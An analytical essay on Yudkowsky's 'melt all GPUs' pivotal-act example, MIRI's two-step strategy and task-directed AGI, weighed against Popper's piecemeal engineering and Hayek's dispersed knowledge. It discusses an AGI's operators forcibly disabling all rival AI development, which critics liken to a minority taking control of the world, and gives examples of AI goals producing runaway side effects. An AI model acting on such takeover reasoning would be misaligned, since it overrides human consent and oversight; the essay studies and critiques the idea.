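# The "melt all GPUs" example of a pivotal act, and whether pure prevention can avoid redesigning society

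## Where the example comes from and what it was meant to show

"Melt all GPUs" is a thought experiment in AI safety in which the operators of a very capable AI use it to destroy the world's AI chips, so that nobody else can build an AI that kills everyone. It is Eliezer Yudkowsky's stock example of a "pivotal act", an action that decisively raises the chance of a good long-run future. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The best-known wording comes from his written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on September 5, 2021: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." The nanosystems are hypothetical molecular-scale machines. Yudkowsky said in the same message that he did not plan to do this, and he has since said that he does not advocate it.

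Yudkowsky told Ngo that this was his usual example. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, still treats "burn all GPUs" as the traditional pivotal act, and credits Yudkowsky with a later variant in which the chips survive but can no longer train AI. He has since reached a much larger audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares that became a bestseller as soon as it appeared in September 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) look back on the book's first year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

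A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many calculations at the same time. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because training one requires an enormous number of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Companies now train their largest models on many thousands of these chips. In the example, "GPUs" stands for AI chips in general. Yudkowsky picked them because he thinks extra computing power can turn a tolerable system into a lethal one. When Ngo asked what he meant by "cranking up" an AI, he said he meant letting it run longer loops "over more GPUs".

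Both the AI that Yudkowsky fears and the AI that would melt the GPUs are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An aligned AI reliably does what its operators intend, without catastrophic side effects. In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept much less than this, an AGI that completed one great feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not think researchers are on course to achieve even that.

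### What counts as a pivotal act

The standard definition of a pivotal act comes from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained the ideas of AI alignment. It defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The page originally used "pivotal" for disasters too, such as an AI taking over the universe for its own ends. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, limited the word to good outcomes, because researchers kept needing a term for those alone. The new term for disasters of the same size was "existential catastrophes".

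Yudkowsky asks people not to stretch the term "pivotal act". He worries about researchers who justify a comfortable project by a chain of small influences: AI causes unemployment, unemployment makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostility makes an arms race harder to prevent. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market is pivotal in his sense, but copying fifty researchers into computers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed would be. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would have decades or centuries to work on it while little time passed for their rivals.

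The Arbital page explains the difference with a deck of cards, dealt until an ace turns up. The few aces stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. The deck may also hold a joker that permanently prevents any ace from coming up, which would matter enormously without necessarily being good. Melting all GPUs looks most like the joker. It would stop superintelligence from being built without producing a good one, so its value would depend on what people did with the time.

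In conversation, people in the field mostly use "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean an act that ends the acute risk period, when nothing prevents some actor from destroying the world with AGI. A delay of a few years does not qualify on its own. Somebody must either have a second plan that turns those years into a lasting good outcome or be able to extend the delay for as long as it takes. The older version of the Arbital page listed preventing all hostile superintelligences among the pivotal events, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. It listed a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

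Some alignment researchers think the concept of a pivotal act is misleading. One compared the problem to nuclear power plant safety, which comes mostly from protections at many points that keep one failure from spreading, and very little from a single decisive rescue. On this view, researchers who look for pivotal acts will tend to find heroic ones and overlook steady pressures that could change the course of events without any one decisive moment. Defenders of the concept reply that many helpful measures together can still leave anyone free to build a fatal AGI, so anyone with a plan should be able to say how the acute risk period ends. The two sides disagree about whether small changes add up, which the definition of a pivotal act cannot settle.

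### Why Yudkowsky thinks the world needs one

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from the moment when AGI exists and its builders could scale it up to a dangerous level. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have it for the first three months to two years. A group that small might decide not to scale it that far. Then the know-how spreads until many actors have code that would destroy the world if scaled up enough, and he expects one of them to do so regardless of what the others do. Somebody therefore has to use the early period to make the later one safe. Yudkowsky knows of no sufficient act that people could perform without AGI. If there were one, he said, "we could go do that thing right now". So the few who have AGI must first align it and then use it to perform such an act.

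He set the argument out again in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He estimated that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. Restraint among the big companies, he argued, delays the deadline but does not remove it, because algorithms improve and weaker actors with less computing power become able to build AGI. The only exception he allowed was a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth. He also rejected the idea of building a weak system and declaring victory, comparing it to building a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a rival laboratory that catches up six months later.

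The three months and the two years are Yudkowsky's judgement, and he gave Ngo no calculation for them. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about the length of this period and its geopolitics, and remarked that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". He also suggested gentler candidates. An AI might speed up alignment research. Better monitoring of AGI projects might let the United States and China work on a joint one without each fearing that the other was racing in secret. A convincing demonstration of the danger might persuade world leaders to slow down.

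Yudkowsky rejected all of these. An AI that can solve alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing nanosystems. He thought monitoring on the scale required was politically unrealistic, and that more limited monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread. An AI that produced arguments strong enough to move governments would be practising superhuman manipulation, which he thought was about the worst skill to try to align. Much of his disagreement with Ngo is about whether an AI can be better than people at research without the general, goal-directed planning that would make it dangerous. Ngo thought this plausible for the first systems above human level, while Yudkowsky thought it possible in principle but unlikely in the time available. If Ngo is right, the world may not need an act on the scale of melting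 all GPUs.

### What he uses the example for

Yudkowsky uses the example mainly as a measure of an AI's power. People often propose to make an AI safe by keeping it weak or narrow. In "AGI Ruin" he responds by asking how their method could align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He writes that many proposals fail this test because the system either can't do anything that large, or can but is no longer easy to align. He and Ngo also discussed a machine that only proves mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky thought it might be a good deal easier to build safely, and said he would switch to that research at once if printing out a proof could save the world, but he knew of no proof that would.

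Yudkowsky also wanted an example that was about as far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that a public figure can support without looking like an extremist, as a real pivotal act would have to be. He told Ngo that no act powerful enough to be pivotal lies inside that window, and that such an act might be too much even for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which much of his audience belongs. He also wanted an example he could disown, so that when somebody asks "How dare you?!", he can reply that he doesn't actually plan on doing that.

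Point 6 of "AGI Ruin" is Yudkowsky's most careful statement of the example, with "burn" in place of "melt". He begins with the need to align an AI to do "some single very large thing", strong enough to "flip the gameboard". He writes that burning all GPUs is the example he usually gives, but that he does not think anyone would want to do it with a powerful AGI. He calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of what it would take to stop others from destroying the world within six months or three years. In a parenthesis, he explains why it has to be an overestimate. If burning all GPUs were no harder than necessary, it would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right answer, and he could not deny wanting it. His denial therefore depends on an easier act also being enough.

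He calls the act needlessly hard to align because of its setting. The machines would have to operate in the open, all over the Earth, in surroundings too complicated for anyone to describe in full. They would have to reach their targets without hurting people or damaging the infrastructure people depend on. The designers would have to get all of this right in advance, since they could not practise. He notes later in the list that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs "because people will notice".

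In 2021 he had described the example a little differently. Its power level and political distance both seemed to him "around the right levels", but he considered it a poor choice because of the amount of alignment work involved. He did not offer the example as an exact estimate in either version, so an argument that depends on its details, such as why chips or why melting, reads more into it than he intended.

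### The example, the unnamed act and the public demands

Readers easily confuse the example with the act that Yudkowsky says he really has in mind. He told Ngo that this act was more alignable than melting GPUs, and that it was outside the Overton window "just like this is". He has not said publicly what the act is, so outsiders cannot check his claim that an easier one exists. His denial that melting GPUs is the real proposal also does not rule out a similarly drastic one. One reader of the transcript asked whether it had ever reassured anybody to learn that he had something just as extreme in mind instead. Another replied that it did, because the indirection made clear that the discussion was theoretical.

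Yudkowsky disowns only the GPU example. He still believes that somebody with an aligned AGI would have to do something of this size, but he has no such AGI and does not expect anyone to have one on the present course. In a later online exchange he added that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to melt all GPUs, even if the alignment problem were solved. He also did not expect the owners of the big AI laboratories or their governments to go along knowingly with any deliberate pivotal act. He had already asked readers of the conversation with Ngo not to present whatever he discussed as his main idea, and to write instead that he had "sketched a hypothetical", which is an accurate description of the GPU example.

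Other people have come closer to proposing a pivotal act. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) criticizes acquaintances who argue, "sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously", that a team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down every other AGI project.

Yudkowsky publicly asks for something different. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called on policymakers to "shut it all down." *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. His institute, MIRI, has since drafted a sample treaty, which its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) presents as a demonstration that countries could halt frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues were still recruiting for the cause and giving away a thousand copies of the book.

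Governments would meet these demands through law and treaty, without the help of an AGI. The demands correspond to the exception he allowed in "AGI Ruin", a halt to progress everywhere. He told Ngo in 2021 that governments would not even monitor all AGI projects effectively, so he is now campaigning for something he used to treat as out of reach. Such a treaty could also end or postpone the acute risk period. It raises some of the same questions about worldwide prevention as melting GPUs does, which is one reason people confuse the two.

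### The word "only"

The 2021 sentence has "only" in brackets, which Yudkowsky meant as an engineering limit on the AI's task. Read politically, the word could seem to imply that the machines would leave everything except GPUs as it was. On the Arbital page, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would allow people to build an AI that does "that thing and not some other things" and is much safer as a result. A narrow task gives the designers fewer instructions to get right and the AI fewer subjects to think about. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected the first workable alignment method, if there ever was one, to be about 98% a matter of keeping the AI's thoughts away from dangerous topics that the task did not absolutely require.

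The boundary would be difficult to hold. Yudkowsky made the comparison that an AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the skill is the same, unless its designers do extra work to stop it. In the later exchange, he wrote that if operators had machines that could safely find and melt every cluster of GPUs on Earth, it would probably not be much harder to tell them to melt other things, or to make a credible threat to do so. Keeping the machines to GPUs would therefore depend on the operators' orders and on any restrictions the designers managed to build in.

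Limiting the AI's task also does not limit the consequences for everybody else. An AI could do exactly one thing, without error, and still upend the lives of people who had depended on the chips. Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise. He described the act as politically unacceptable in the same message in which he wrote "only", and he was not using the word to defend the act. The further claim that pure prevention leaves a society free to arrange itself as it likes needs premises about people and institutions that he does not supply in his remarks on alignment.

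## The argument that prevention leaves society's design alone

The claim that a pivotal act could leave society's design alone comes mostly from Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI. They treated preventing a catastrophe and choosing a long-run future as separate jobs, and wanted whoever did the first to leave the second to others. Nobody at MIRI wrote this out as a defence of melting GPUs, which Yudkowsky does not advocate. The argument is spread across a strategy document, an essay on the temptations of power and a group of reference pages about giving an AI a limited task.

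### MIRI's two steps

MIRI (2017) explained in a fundraising appeal how it thought the arrival of AGI could turn out well. The staff worked backwards from a good outcome, asking what would most likely have to come just before it, and repeated the question until they reached something people could do at the time.

MIRI wanted humanity to work out the best possible long-run future and bring it about. It thought nobody could yet say much with confidence about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period in which to develop better judgement and learn to align far more ambitious AI systems. The acute risk period would have to end first, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure to turn out terribly. MIRI called this sequence a "two-step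 process".

The rest of the list describes how the first step might happen. MIRI expected it to require a new technology, which an AGI would develop by doing a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The AGI should have only the capabilities it needed for this, because each additional one would make alignment harder. Its developers would need a technological lead, tight security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of how their system solved problems. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

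Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* to correct readers who took the list for MIRI's own plan. He said the list described what the staff would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. He added in the discussion that a suitable project would need moral humility, which he explained as "not rushing ahead to implement every idea that sounds good to them". A reader replied that MIRI had once hoped to go straight to an AI that would act on its own for humanity's good, and had never explained why it now wanted two steps.

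By 2024 MIRI expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research, according to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The two steps can stay in the same order under this new strategy, because the first step could be a treaty instead of an action by an AGI.

### Soares on leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time of the 2017 appeal, said that some people would probably have to perform a pivotal act. Others asked whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. In 2022 he agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but argued that without one, the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He did not expect a committee to do it well, judging by how existing committees perform.

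He also thought it morally imperative that this small group not directly decide how the future goes. He proposed that they end the immediate danger, keep their "fingerprints" off the future, and pass the question of what to do next to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. They would not lock in their own opinions, or those of any company, government or nation, or even those of everyone alive today. To illustrate the problem with locking in opinions, Soares asked readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place two thousand years ago.

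Soares acknowledged an enormous moral hazard, since people with that much power could use it for their own ends, but he gave several reasons to think they could resist. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people have time to study the options before committing to one. A team able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he expected such people to see why they should not impose their own values, since most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. All the serious alignment researchers he knew of were already trying to avoid shaping the outcome to their own preferences, and they often said that if a team does the job properly, it should not matter which team it is.

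Several of these are predictions about the character of people who do not yet hold the power in question. Soares based them on his acquaintance with a small research field whose members had never held such power, so what they said about it is weak evidence of what they would do. His point about time pressure is stronger, because hurried people make bad decisions whatever their character. He deliberately did not say what the healthy process would be, because he had found that many people hear any specific plan as one more faction's opinion about the future.

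One reader who strongly agreed with him noted that a future left open could contain torture, so someone whose first concern is to abolish suffering has a reason to settle at least one thing in advance. Keeping the future open is therefore a moral position that people can reject, even though it settles much less than a blueprint would.

### A limited task or humanity's considered values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes Yudkowsky's earlier idea for keeping the programmers' opinions out of the future. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a superintelligent AI would do what the people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the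 refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but the AI would leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree about them.

If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that even they could have chosen without ruining the future for everyone after them. CEV and melting GPUs are almost opposite ways of doing this. An AI following CEV would have to take everyone's values into account by forming a view about everything people care about, and keep acting on that view indefinitely. Melting GPUs is an attempt to leave values out, since the AI would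 need no view about how people should live.

MIRI's staff considered CEV much too hard for a first attempt, so they thought a limited task should come first. CEV is open-ended, and even terms like "know more" seem to have values built into them. The AI might also need several layers of learning just to understand the instruction. Arbital recommends that, if AGI is twenty years away or less, people think in terms of an AI that performs "some relatively simple pivotal act". They can agree in advance to try CEV later with a second AI.

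The AI that would go first is a task-directed AGI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients would be difficult, but it might be easier than fully describing everything that matters. Yudkowsky hoped only that this approach might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

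Arbital's *Minimality principle* holds that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world six months afterwards. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires of the AI, so a plan can satisfy the principle and still be very hard on the people who live through it. An alarming-looking plan that needs only engineering knowledge may be preferable to a gentle-looking one that requires the AI to search every field for strategies. Designers should likewise permit risky kinds of thought within the AI as rarely as possible and check the results.

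In a 2022 online debate, a MIRI staff member defended attempting a pivotal act before CEV, against a critic who wanted researchers to work out CEV before AGI arrived. The staff member compared a pivotal act to placing two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate. Such a task would require the AI to learn far fewer human values than CEV would. The staff member also argued that CEV might take decades of practice with working AGIs, while AGI might be only eight or twenty-five years away, so something would have to keep the world safe until CEV was ready. In this view, an AI that got CEV 95% right could also do far more harm than one that got a limited task 95% right.

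The critic said that this amounted to taking over the world, installing an interim regime and working out afterwards what to do with the power. The staff member answered that rushing straight to CEV would take just as much control of the world and leave less time to decide how to use it, whereas a limited act would at least give humanity the option of waiting. This is a good reason to prefer the limited act to CEV, but in giving it the staff member concedes that somebody would control the world.

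Another researcher doubted that the limited task is easier, because what an agent wants might have a short mathematical description, whereas an instruction to do something "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has such a description of what humans want, and that training a dangerously intelligent AI to find one, using only examples from safe situations, would be much harder. His answer does not make side effects easier to define, and the political argument also depends on what counts as a side effect.

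### The argument in five premises

Together these ideas suggest the following argument. It is a reconstruction, since neither MIRI nor Soares nor Yudkowsky has stated it in this form.

1. The act has one bounded purpose, which is to stop anyone from destroying the world with AGI.
2. The operators can identify its target without a view of how society should work.
3. Its effects on everything outside the target are small.
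4. It is over once the operators have carried it out.
5. All later decisions about society return to other people.

The conclusion is that the act prevents a disaster without redesigning society.

Each premise rules out one way the operators could end up planning society. If they needed a theory of how people should live to pick out the target, they would be planning society from the start. If the act had large effects elsewhere, they would be remaking society by accident. If it needed permanent upkeep, somebody would become a permanent authority, and if the operators kept the later decisions for themselves, they would be a government.

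If all five premises are true, the argument is strong. Someone who puts out a fire in a parliament building influences every law the parliament later passes, without voting on any of them. The AI's operators would influence everything after the act in much the same way, since in Yudkowsky's view nobody would otherwise be alive to decide anything. Soares wanted to allow this kind of influence but rule out choosing what people then do. The comparison works only if the act leaves society's institutions usable, as putting out the fire leaves the parliament building usable.

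### Four senses of "narrow"

People who call a pivotal act narrow may mean any of four things. Its purpose is narrow if the operators want only one thing from it. Its target is narrow if it acts directly on a small and well-defined class of objects. Its method is narrow if it requires little power and few kinds of action or thought. Its effect is narrow if little else changes as a result.

Suppose a machine in a workshop has jammed while running and may injure someone, and an engineer stops it by cutting off the whole town's electricity. Her purpose is narrow, since she only wants to stop one machine, and so is her method, since she only opens a switch. But her target is the town's entire supply, and the effects reach everyone who depends on it, including bakers with bread in the oven and patients on breathing machines at home. She intended none of these effects, but her narrow purpose did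 not prevent them. A smaller target would help but might not be enough. If the machine were the pump that supplies the town's water, disconnecting it alone would still leave the town without water.

Melting all GPUs also has a narrow purpose, and its target is a class of objects that people can at least describe. But the method is extremely broad, and Yudkowsky thinks any sufficient act would take great power. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes this judgement from *AGI Ruin* with approval. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with a limited task might need only limited material and mental powers, but he warned that such limits are hard to build, for much the same reason that it is hard to build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

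AI designers have their own version of the engineer's problem. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* discusses the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney cartoon, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. In a simple version, the broomstick gets a score U of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. Even with only one cauldron, a deadline and a maximum score, a broomstick that maximizes its expected score, E[U], always has a reason to fetch another bucket. It is maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches 1 because its camera might be faulty, and another bucket might raise that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. An AI ordered to make sure that no GPU survived could likewise always search one more building.

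The designers can change the rule so that the broomstick accepts any plan for which E[U] ≥ 0.95. It then has no reason to prefer ever greater efforts. But flooding the workshop still passes the test, as does filling the cauldron neatly and then destroying the world after 1 pm. The designers therefore have to add separate limits on effort and side effects.

*Low impact* explains why a general limit on side effects is hard to write. An AI told to cure cancer while changing as little as possible might kill people to keep the death rate constant. So the designers have to exempt the effects they accept, and choosing those may require a value judgement. The examples of acceptable effects include a fall in hospitals' income and a rise in world population, both of which would matter a good deal to a government. A pivotal act would itself have "a very vast impact" in one sense, since it may decide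 the fate of many galaxies, and the designers would have to exempt that too. An AI could therefore have a low impact by its designers' measure and still transform a society, if the transformation followed from the task they gave it.

### What the sources assert and what a reader must add

MIRI and Yudkowsky plainly assert premise 1. MIRI also wanted a good long-run future, which was why it wanted to buy time, but that goal would not be part of the AI's instructions.

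They also assert something close to premise 2, that describing a limited task takes far less knowledge of human values than describing a good world. In the discussion attached to Arbital's account of task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making and its long-term effect on society. He left the long-range forecasting to the humans who give the orders. This simplifies the AI's job, but somebody still has to decide that making the burrito, or destroying the chips, is a good idea. People also have to decide where the task's boundary lies. Yudkowsky once described a version of the example, which he also would not carry out, that would melt only computing clusters with more than four GPUs. Choosing such a number may require judging which uses of computing matter, depending on what the category covers and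 who relies on it.

The reader has to supply premise 3. The "acceptable" collateral damage in Arbital's *Pivotal act* need not be small, since people may accept a great deal when the alternative is everybody's death. The minimality principle doesn't support the premise either, since it ranks plans by how dangerous the AI's thinking is. One participant in a discussion of AI safety strategies came closer to the premise by imagining a command to an AI to provide the ability to shut down unsafe projects "while minimizing disruption to the current world order / status quo". But this only expresses a preference, and if every sufficient act is highly disruptive, the AI could obey perfectly and still cause enormous disruption.

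Premise 4 is true of the AI's task almost by definition. Tasks, in Arbital's words, "can be accomplished and done", and an AI could finish melting the chips. But the acute risk period would end only if nobody could then replace them. The same imaginary command also includes a request for the ability to shut projects down "for the foreseeable future", which is a lasting arrangement. For premise 4 to be true of the world as well as the AI's task, a reader has to add a claim about what happens to the chip factories and the people who know how to run them.

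Soares states premise 5 as an aim, and his reasons for confidence are reasons to hope that the operators would honour it. Arbital gives a reason to doubt that they would, because users of a task-directed AGI face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas the makers of an autonomous AI face it mainly during development. Wei Dai, a researcher who compared several AI safety strategies, judged that an AI that performs one pivotal task and then waits for orders is easier to make safe than an autonomous one, but depends much more on the humans in charge. Operators who choose the AI that is easier to align keep more decisions for themselves, including whether to hand power back.

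## What makes an intervention social engineering

Critics of pivotal acts reply that anyone who changes the whole world at once is engineering society, even if they only want to prevent a disaster. "Social engineering" here means a planner's deliberate change of a society's institutions or practices, not the computer security sense of tricking people. Melting all GPUs fits this definition because people everywhere use the chips and the operators would deliberately end that use. But a town council that lowers a speed limit also fits it, and few people find that alarming, so the critics must mean something more specific.

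### A political problem and a technical answer

In an online debate about how to keep people from building AGI, one critic objected that the idea of a pivotal act "tries to turn a political problem into a technological one". The critic argued that forbidding people to build AGI restricts their freedom, and that either a majority can agree on the restriction and enforce it against a minority, or a minority can use overwhelming power to enforce it against everybody else. The critic considered "pivotal act" a nice name for the second option.

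The critic knew that melting GPUs was only an example, and granted that the device need not kill anyone. But the critic argued that it would still be a weapon, and that people dislike having weapons pointed at them even when the owner promises it is for their own good. If the whole world agreed to the act beforehand, the critic added, it would be regulation, followed by a strange kind of robot police.

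The other participant broadly accepted this description of the politics, but said that any rules strict enough to stop people from training an AI across many home computers would also be quite authoritarian. The critic agreed that all the options were bad. Neither of them, then, thought prevention could leave everyone's freedom as it was. The critic objected most to a few people imposing the restriction on everyone else without asking.

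The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the same temptation decades earlier, in a passage that *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) quotes at the start of a chapter on Popper. Berlin wrote that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, which experts or machines can settle. He concluded that people who put their faith in some world-transforming event have to believe that every political problem can become a technological one.

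The ends of a pivotal act are only partly agreed. Almost everybody wants to avoid being killed by an AI, but people disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and how much they would give up to make it less likely. Engineers cannot settle the second disagreement, however good their machines are. Melting all GPUs is therefore a purely technical problem only for someone who already shares Yudkowsky's forecast and thinks the reduction in risk is worth the sacrifice. Yudkowsky does not advocate the act, nor does he claim that it is a purely technical problem for everyone.

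A different critic called the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Brainstorming stories about nanobots that destroy GPUs is more appealing than the messy problem of reducing the danger from AI, this critic said, because the stories are clear and crisp. The critic also complained that people who start by dividing actions into pivotal and non-pivotal go on to divide AI systems into strong and weak, and then safety tools into those that work on strong systems and those that don't, until they see few things as matters of degree. As a challenge, the critic asked for examples of pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

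A defender of the concept answered that AGI is new, so a lack of precedents proves little. The defender also argued that describing a specific sequence of events makes people notice how hard the problem is without making it any harder, and that vague plans feel more hopeful because nobody has had to face their trade-offs.

The "wrong-way reduction" objection is only partly fair to Yudkowsky. He uses the GPU example to test other people's alignment methods, and the objection would apply better to someone who treated it as a plan. It also concerns how researchers think, and they could think badly without doing anything to society. But when people simplify the problem, they tend to leave out what the first critic cared about, such as who agreed to the act and what everybody would do the next day.

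### Fighting one evil without a second try

In chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal" social engineering and condemned the "utopian" kind. Utopian engineers begin with a blueprint for a whole society, because they believe that nobody can act rationally without first deciding on the final goal. Piecemeal engineers need plans only for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. Popper described them as "searching for, and fighting against, the greatest and most urgent evils of society" (quoted in J. McKenzie Alexander, *We can work it out*, 2024).

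Popper thought utopian engineering would probably lead to dictatorship. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planners need enough power to override complaints. The job also takes generations, and later rulers may not want what the first ones wanted. Above all, he thought the planners could not know enough. The sociology needed for large-scale engineering was "simply non-existent", because it had to come from experience that nobody had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds his argument that larger changes have larger unexpected repercussions, which force the planners to improvise. By then they may have silenced the critics who could have told them what was going wrong.

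Melting all GPUs is piecemeal engineering if judged by its aim, because the operators would fight a single evil and would need no picture of an ideal society. Popper also believed that governments should try to reduce suffering before they try to increase happiness, and human extinction would seem to be as urgent an evil as any. But one of his reasons for this priority was that people can agree about misery because they "all know it from experience", and the evils he listed were familiar ones like poverty, war and disease. Nobody has experienced the catastrophe that Yudkowsky predicts, so people have to judge it from arguments about machines that do not yet exist, and the agreement that Popper counted on may be missing.

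The act is utopian in its scale and method. A piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time and compares the results with what he expected. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes Popper's further rule that the engineer should avoid reforms so complex that he can't disentangle causes and effects. Operators who destroyed the chips everywhere would affect every institution that relied on them at about the same time, leaving no untouched country for comparison.

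They also couldn't practise. In point 11 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky rules out "1000 failed tries". He is talking about machine learning, in which engineers usually let a system fail an enormous number of times in a setting where failure does little harm and uses few resources. Here the AI would have to apply what it had learned in such settings to a huge task it had never attempted.

Popper and Yudkowsky both think people learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky writes that people can work out quite difficult things when they get many tries, and he attributes most of the danger of AGI to the need to get important things right on the first try. Popper concluded that reformers should stick to changes they can correct. Yudkowsky thinks this option is disappearing, because somebody will eventually run a dangerous AGI for the first time whether or not anyone performs a pivotal act. If he is right about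 that, doing nothing is also an unrepeatable experiment, and Popper's advice does not favour it. Otherwise, there is still time for trial and error, and melting the chips would be the reckless choice.

Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering is harder to apply than it looks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when he wrote his two books on the subject he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, partly because he thought the Russian revolution was progressive. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he also said that in practice the two approaches differ less in scale than in caution and in readiness for surprises. So the size of the act alone does not make it utopian. The operators might qualify as piecemeal engineers if they could advance slowly, watch for harm and stop. This would be very difficult with machines that reproduce themselves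 and work in the open all over the Earth.

Cornelissen raises a more basic doubt, arguing that the line between piecemeal and utopian engineering is difficult to maintain without a broader idea of reason than Popper's. Popper wanted to bring the scientific method into politics, but he also kept facts strictly apart from decisions. His method can therefore help people choose means to an end, but it gives them no rational way to choose the end. In the GPU example, the operators would be deciding for everyone that AGI is the most urgent evil and that it justifies this particular sacrifice, even if they decided nothing else.

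Alexander objects that Popper left out a third possibility, which is to consider a group of connected problems together without trying to rebuild society. He thinks this is sensible when solving one problem makes another better or worse. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which every possible arrangement of a society is a point on a landscape and better arrangements are higher up. A reformer who only takes small steps uphill will stop on the nearest hill, even if a much higher one stands across the valley. Econlib makes a similar complaint about American health care, which reformers built piece by piece and many people now consider seriously flawed.

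This helps a defender of large acts a little. Yudkowsky believes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", so in Alexander's terms he thinks safety is on the far side of a valley. But Alexander wants planners to examine the connections between problems before they act. The operators in the GPU example would do nearly the reverse, dealing with one problem on a huge scale and leaving other people to sort out its connections with everything else.

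### How much the planners would have to know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, gives the advocates more help. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is never all in one place. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities exist this week. They can't usefully send this knowledge to a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters.

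Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and people who use tin start to economize. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so people who use those adjust too. Tens of thousands of people end up using the scarce materials more sparingly, although no one has given an order and hardly anyone knows the cause.

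Hayek was attacking central planning, which he defined as the direction of a whole economic system according to one unified plan. Applying his argument to a prohibition takes only a small extra step. A planner who wants to decide what every factory should make needs knowledge that only thousands of other people have, while one who wants to forbid a single thing needs only to recognize it. Everybody else can work out how to live without it, using what they know about their own circumstances, as the users of tin do in Hayek's story. If all GPUs were melted, the operators would not have to decide which firms should switch to slower chips or which projects should close. On Hayek's grounds, this is an important difference between preventing something and planning a society.

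However, the comparison with tin fails in one respect. When tin becomes scarce, the remaining tin goes to the people who will pay most for it, and they often have the most pressing uses. If the operators destroy every chip, a hospital that badly needs one cannot buy it from a video-game company. The operators could try to exempt the important uses, but they would then need the scattered knowledge that a simple prohibition does not require.

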